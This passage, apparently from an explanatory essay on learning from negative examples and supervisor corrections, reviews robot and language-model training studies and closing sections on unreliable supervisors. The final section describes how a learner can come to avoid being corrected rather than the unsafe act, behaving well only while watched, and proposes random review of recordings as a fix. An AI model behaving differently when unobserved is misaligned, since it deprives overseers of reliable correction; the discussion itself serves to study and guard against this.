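|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 99.5% |
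| Imitating successes, safe or not | 84.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitating safe successes | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitating safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 88.0% | 99.5% |
| Pairs of safe and unsafe successes (average of three runs) | 90.8% | 98.7% |

In 200 test attempts, imitating safe successes produced 2 more safe attempts than no further training, and training with the pairs produced 7 to 19 more. The weakest of the three runs with pairs had only one more safe attempt than the best imitation run, and Fan and colleagues ran each imitation method just once. An earlier, shorter version of the training with pairs, which didn't balance them across tasks, reached 87.5 percent. Negative examples probably helped, but how the researchers used them also mattered.

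The largest gains from negative examples come from multiple-choice tests. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of a model on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. For each question, they then picked the option with the highest probability under the first copy relative to the second. Accuracy rose from 60 percent to 66 with correct answers alone, and to 81 with both. Doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the correct answers added less than one point on average.

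Correct answers made the right option more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Wrong answers that were nearly right helped most, although even irrelevant text from another test raised accuracy to 70 percent. Hamdan and Yuret think a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science and must have helped it use what it already knew. Their method only ranks given options and can't easily be used to generate answers, so the results don't show that a chatbot would improve as much.

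In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own solutions to 7,500 math problems, then trained it either by rewarding only the correct solutions or by penalizing only the wrong ones. On a separate set of problems, they measured how often the model was right on one try and how often at least one of 256 tries was right.

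| Training | Right on one try | Right at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewarding correct solutions | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalizing wrong solutions | 75.7% | 96.9% |

Penalties alone worked slightly better than rewards when the model had one try, though rewards had a small lead on two harder tests. The advantage of penalties was more consistent over many tries. A model rewarded for its correct solutions concentrates on them and loses other correct solutions, much as the size principle leads a learner to forbid whatever it hasn't seen. The penalized model keeps those alternatives, which is closer to natural liberty.

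The credit problem appears here too, since Zhu and colleagues gave every word of a wrong solution the same penalty, even though many of those words are fine. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a model to imitate 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. The fine-tuned model still did much better on a math competition than a standard version of the same model, and was only 5 to 10 percent behind a model trained on correct solutions. Penalizing wrong solutions does less damage than one might expect because, as Zhu and colleagues show, the penalty hardly changes words the model is almost certain about, such as those that grammar requires.

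Mathematical errors are not violations of a norm, and results on safety are more mixed. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on examples of safe behavior made reasoning models safer with one dataset but had little effect, or a harmful one, with others. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), training three models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers made them safer at first than training on safe answers alone, but they lost some of that safety when later fine-tuned for other purposes.

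*DT-Guard* (2026) describes a model that screens requests and answers for harm. Its average score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after extra training on correct decisions about difficult cases, then to 0.878 after training on pairs of correct and incorrect decisions. Because the training on pairs came second, part of its effect may depend on the earlier step.

Training on pairs can also fail completely. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, three attempts at preference training left the model as willing to help with harmful requests as before. In one attempt, the model learned to tell good answers from bad almost perfectly by the training measure, but what it wrote didn't change. The report attributes the failure to a small dataset and the model's strong existing tendency to comply.

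### Where the violations come from

Producing negative examples can be dangerous outside a simulator. Fan and colleagues got their 202 unsafe successes from a simulator, where nothing breaks. They also ran a real robot arm 40 times, and it completed its task unsafely four times, each time because the object slipped or fell from its grip. At that rate, collecting 202 such examples would take about 2,000 real runs. That many unsafe runs would be tolerable with boxes of jello but not with cars. Some earlier active methods needed examples of both obeying and breaking the constraint, and Qiu and colleagues give the danger of violations as a reason for their own method.

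Stops and takeovers reduce the danger because the supervisor can act before the harm occurs, and some programs avoid it by generating hypothetical violations. Negative examples are safer to collect for language models, since a wrong answer in training hurts nobody. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes training a separate model to write plausible but wrong reasoning for another model to learn from. But an agent that can send real emails could cause harm through its mistakes, much as a robot could.

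### Unreliable supervisors

Human supervisors miss things, and some correct much more than others. *DQN-TAMER* models feedback that arrives late, goes missing at random, and stops when the person leaves. In its experiments, losing feedback made earlier learning methods perform worse.

Missing corrections do the most harm to a learner that treats the lack of a correction as approval. If an owner notices only six of ten trips across the rug, the program of Spencer and colleagues would count the other four as good driving. If she goes home, it would count every later trip as good. The formula of Poletti and colleagues handles occasional lapses better because it doesn't assume that a supervisor will stop the robot every time, but both methods assume that someone is watching.

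Supervisors can also be too strict or too lax, and Spencer and colleagues varied this in simulation. A supervisor who intervened at the slightest fault did most of the driving, which left the learner few mistakes to learn from. One who almost never intervened gave the learner too little information. The researchers told their human expert to be as consistent as possible and left less consistent experts to future work.

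### Avoiding the supervisor instead of the act

A learner that receives corrections may learn to avoid being corrected. Spencer and colleagues describe their robot's aim as driving well enough that the expert doesn't have to intervene. This aim is the same as driving safely only if the expert notices everything unsafe.

Their car couldn't exploit the difference, because it based its decisions on position, speed and a map, none of which showed whether the expert was paying attention. A household robot with a camera might be able to. If its owner stops it on nine of ten rug crossings when she is in the room and on none when she is out, the rule that best predicts her stops is "stay off the rug while she is here". The robot can learn this rule from the pattern in the data without intending to deceive anyone. The 18-month-olds who held back only while the angry woman could see them behaved as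 if they had learned a similar rule.

A robot that shares a house with people has to know where they are, so hiding the owner's presence from it is not a practical way to remove the pattern. She could instead review recordings of randomly chosen trips, including those made while she was out, and mark the violations. The robot would then be as likely to be corrected for crossing the rug in an empty house as in front of her.
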